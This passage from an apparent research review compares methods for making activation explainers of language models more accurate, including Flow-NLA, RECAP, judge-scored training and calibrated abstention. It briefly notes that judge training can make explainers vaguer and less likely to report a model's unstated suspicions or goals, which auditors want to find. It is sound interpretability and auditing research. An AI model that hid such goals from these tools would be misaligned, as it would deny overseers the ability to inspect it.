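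The improvement appears on all three models, but most claims still lack support. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the rise in unsupported claims that occurs during standard training, keeping their share near or below its level after the warm start. Vaguer explanations could also lower that share, but they should be less informative. A language model that saw only the explanations classified the source texts equally well with either method, to within one percentage point. When it predicted whether the target would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, its results with Flow-NLA ranged from 4 points worse to 2.4 points better.

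The main drawback is that training is harder, because the reconstructor has to learn a whole distribution of activations, and that distribution shifts whenever the verbalizer changes. Lek and colleagues abandoned an earlier reward that compared activations with samples from the reconstructor, because the samples became too similar to each other. They also caution that differences in how they ran the models limit how confidently one can credit the new reward for the results.

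Flow-NLA gets more information from each activation during training, but it doesn't directly weaken the prior from the warm start. It still penalizes the verbalizer for moving away from its warm-started version. If "Sejong" and "Jungjong" narrow the possibilities equally well, whichever name was more likely after the warm start will remain more likely. Denamganaï's argument about swapped words also applies, since the reward would be the same if the reconstructor learned the swap.

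### Training the target model to stay readable

Dingeto leaves the explainer's training alone and changes the target model. The method, RECAP, is the joint training with linear heads that kept chosen words readable in Pythia-160M. It minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{language}}+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{heads}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and the second is low when the heads can read the chosen content. A larger $w$ puts more weight on readability. Dingeto measures success with new probes and new verbalizers because the model could have adapted to those particular heads.

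Results on synthetic stories show that better evidence can fix some errors but not others. Each story has three details before the token where the explainer reads the activation and two after it. Dingeto collected 2,000 claims from 400 stories for an ordinary target model and again for a RECAP model.

| Claims about | Number of claims | False, ordinary model | False, RECAP model |
|---|---|---|---|
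| Earlier details | 1,200 | 733 | 0 |
| Later details | 800 | 698 | 706 |

RECAP eliminated the errors about earlier details and raised the target's language loss by only 0.001 nats. The verbalizer still stated the later details every time, although the activation couldn't contain them. Each later detail has eight possible values, so blind guessing would produce about 700 errors, almost exactly the number observed.

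The benefit was smaller on Pythia-160M. With heads for 64 common words, new probes could read the words well, but a new verbalizer was less accurate. Only 44% to 46% of the words it stated were true, compared with at most 6% for the ordinary model. The verbalizer also found 29% of the words that were present, compared with 7% for the ordinary model.

With 64 words, the language loss rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% in perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token), though the true difference could be zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 15% to 22% in perplexity. When Dingeto continued training without the heads, most of the gain in readability was gone after 250 steps. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved much of it.

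RECAP also requires choosing in advance what should stay readable. For words outside the chosen set, a probe caught false claims no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. Content can also be readable without influencing what the model does. Altering the activation at the point where Dingeto read it barely changed the model's behaviour.

### Whether the gains reach unusual content

None of these papers reports how the explainer's errors vary with typicality. They break results down by task, type of text or target model. Dingeto groups some results by how common the words are, but those results describe the probes rather than the verbalizer's errors.

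An improved average could therefore come entirely from ordinary content. On Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA lowered the share of false or unsupported claims by 11.8 points. If nine tenths of the claims concerned typical content, a fall of about 13 points on those claims would account for the whole difference, even if the rest did not improve. A test of AVPO could sort the original texts into groups by the probability the supervised inverter assigns them when given an uninformative activation, then compare each group's error rates before and after DPO.

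### Teaching an explainer to stay silent

Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims directly. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text and four possible continuations, then scored each explanation from 1 to 9. Specific, correct claims raised the score and false ones lowered it. Uncheckable claims, including those about the model's inner state, had no effect.

Using the judge throughout training reduced false claims, apparently by making the explanations vaguer. For example, for a text announcing a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA's explanation included UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised NLA's explanation described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing therefore used the judge only in 50 extra training steps after the usual 500. This change substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims with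 only a small increase in vagueness.

However, the NLA also became less likely to report concepts that the researchers had injected into the target's activations. An injected concept doesn't appear in the source text, so a judge that checks claims against the text would probably mark it as false. The same training could make an NLA less likely to report an unstated suspicion or goal, which is what auditors most want to find.

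How often an explainer should stay silent depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a true claim earns 1 point, a false claim loses $c$ points and silence earns nothing. A claim with probability $p$ of being true is worth making if

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If training doesn't penalize false claims, any guess can raise the explainer's score. If a true claim earns 1 point and the penalty for a false one is 4 points, the explainer should make a claim only when it is more than 80% sure.

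This rule requires usable probabilities, and Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found some in existing oracles. An oracle's probability for the confidence label "very high" separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.81. When they scored a list of candidate words directly, at least 90% of the more confident half of the answers were correct for each of the four oracles. They describe training oracles to be calibrated as a complementary approach.

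Training an explainer to abstain also requires examples where it should abstain. These are hard to get from ordinary text, because failing to find a detail in an activation doesn't prove that it isn't there. Dingeto's stories could supply such examples, since an activation can't contain a random detail that appears later in the story. Dingeto's monitor, which gives a verdict only when a probe is more than 90% confident, correctly gave no verdict on any of the 800 claims about later details.

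An explainer that can abstain still favors typical answers, because unusual claims are the least likely to reach its confidence threshold. Take the earlier example with 900 A's, 100 B's and a signal that is right 80% of the time. When the signal indicates A, the input is an A 97% of the time, so an explainer with an 80% threshold answers "A". When the signal indicates B, neither type reaches 80%, so the explainer abstains. It abstains on 260 inputs, including 80 of the 100 B's, and never answers "B". An auditor can find those 80 B's by investigating the abstentions, but will miss every B if they take an abstention to mean that nothing is wrong.
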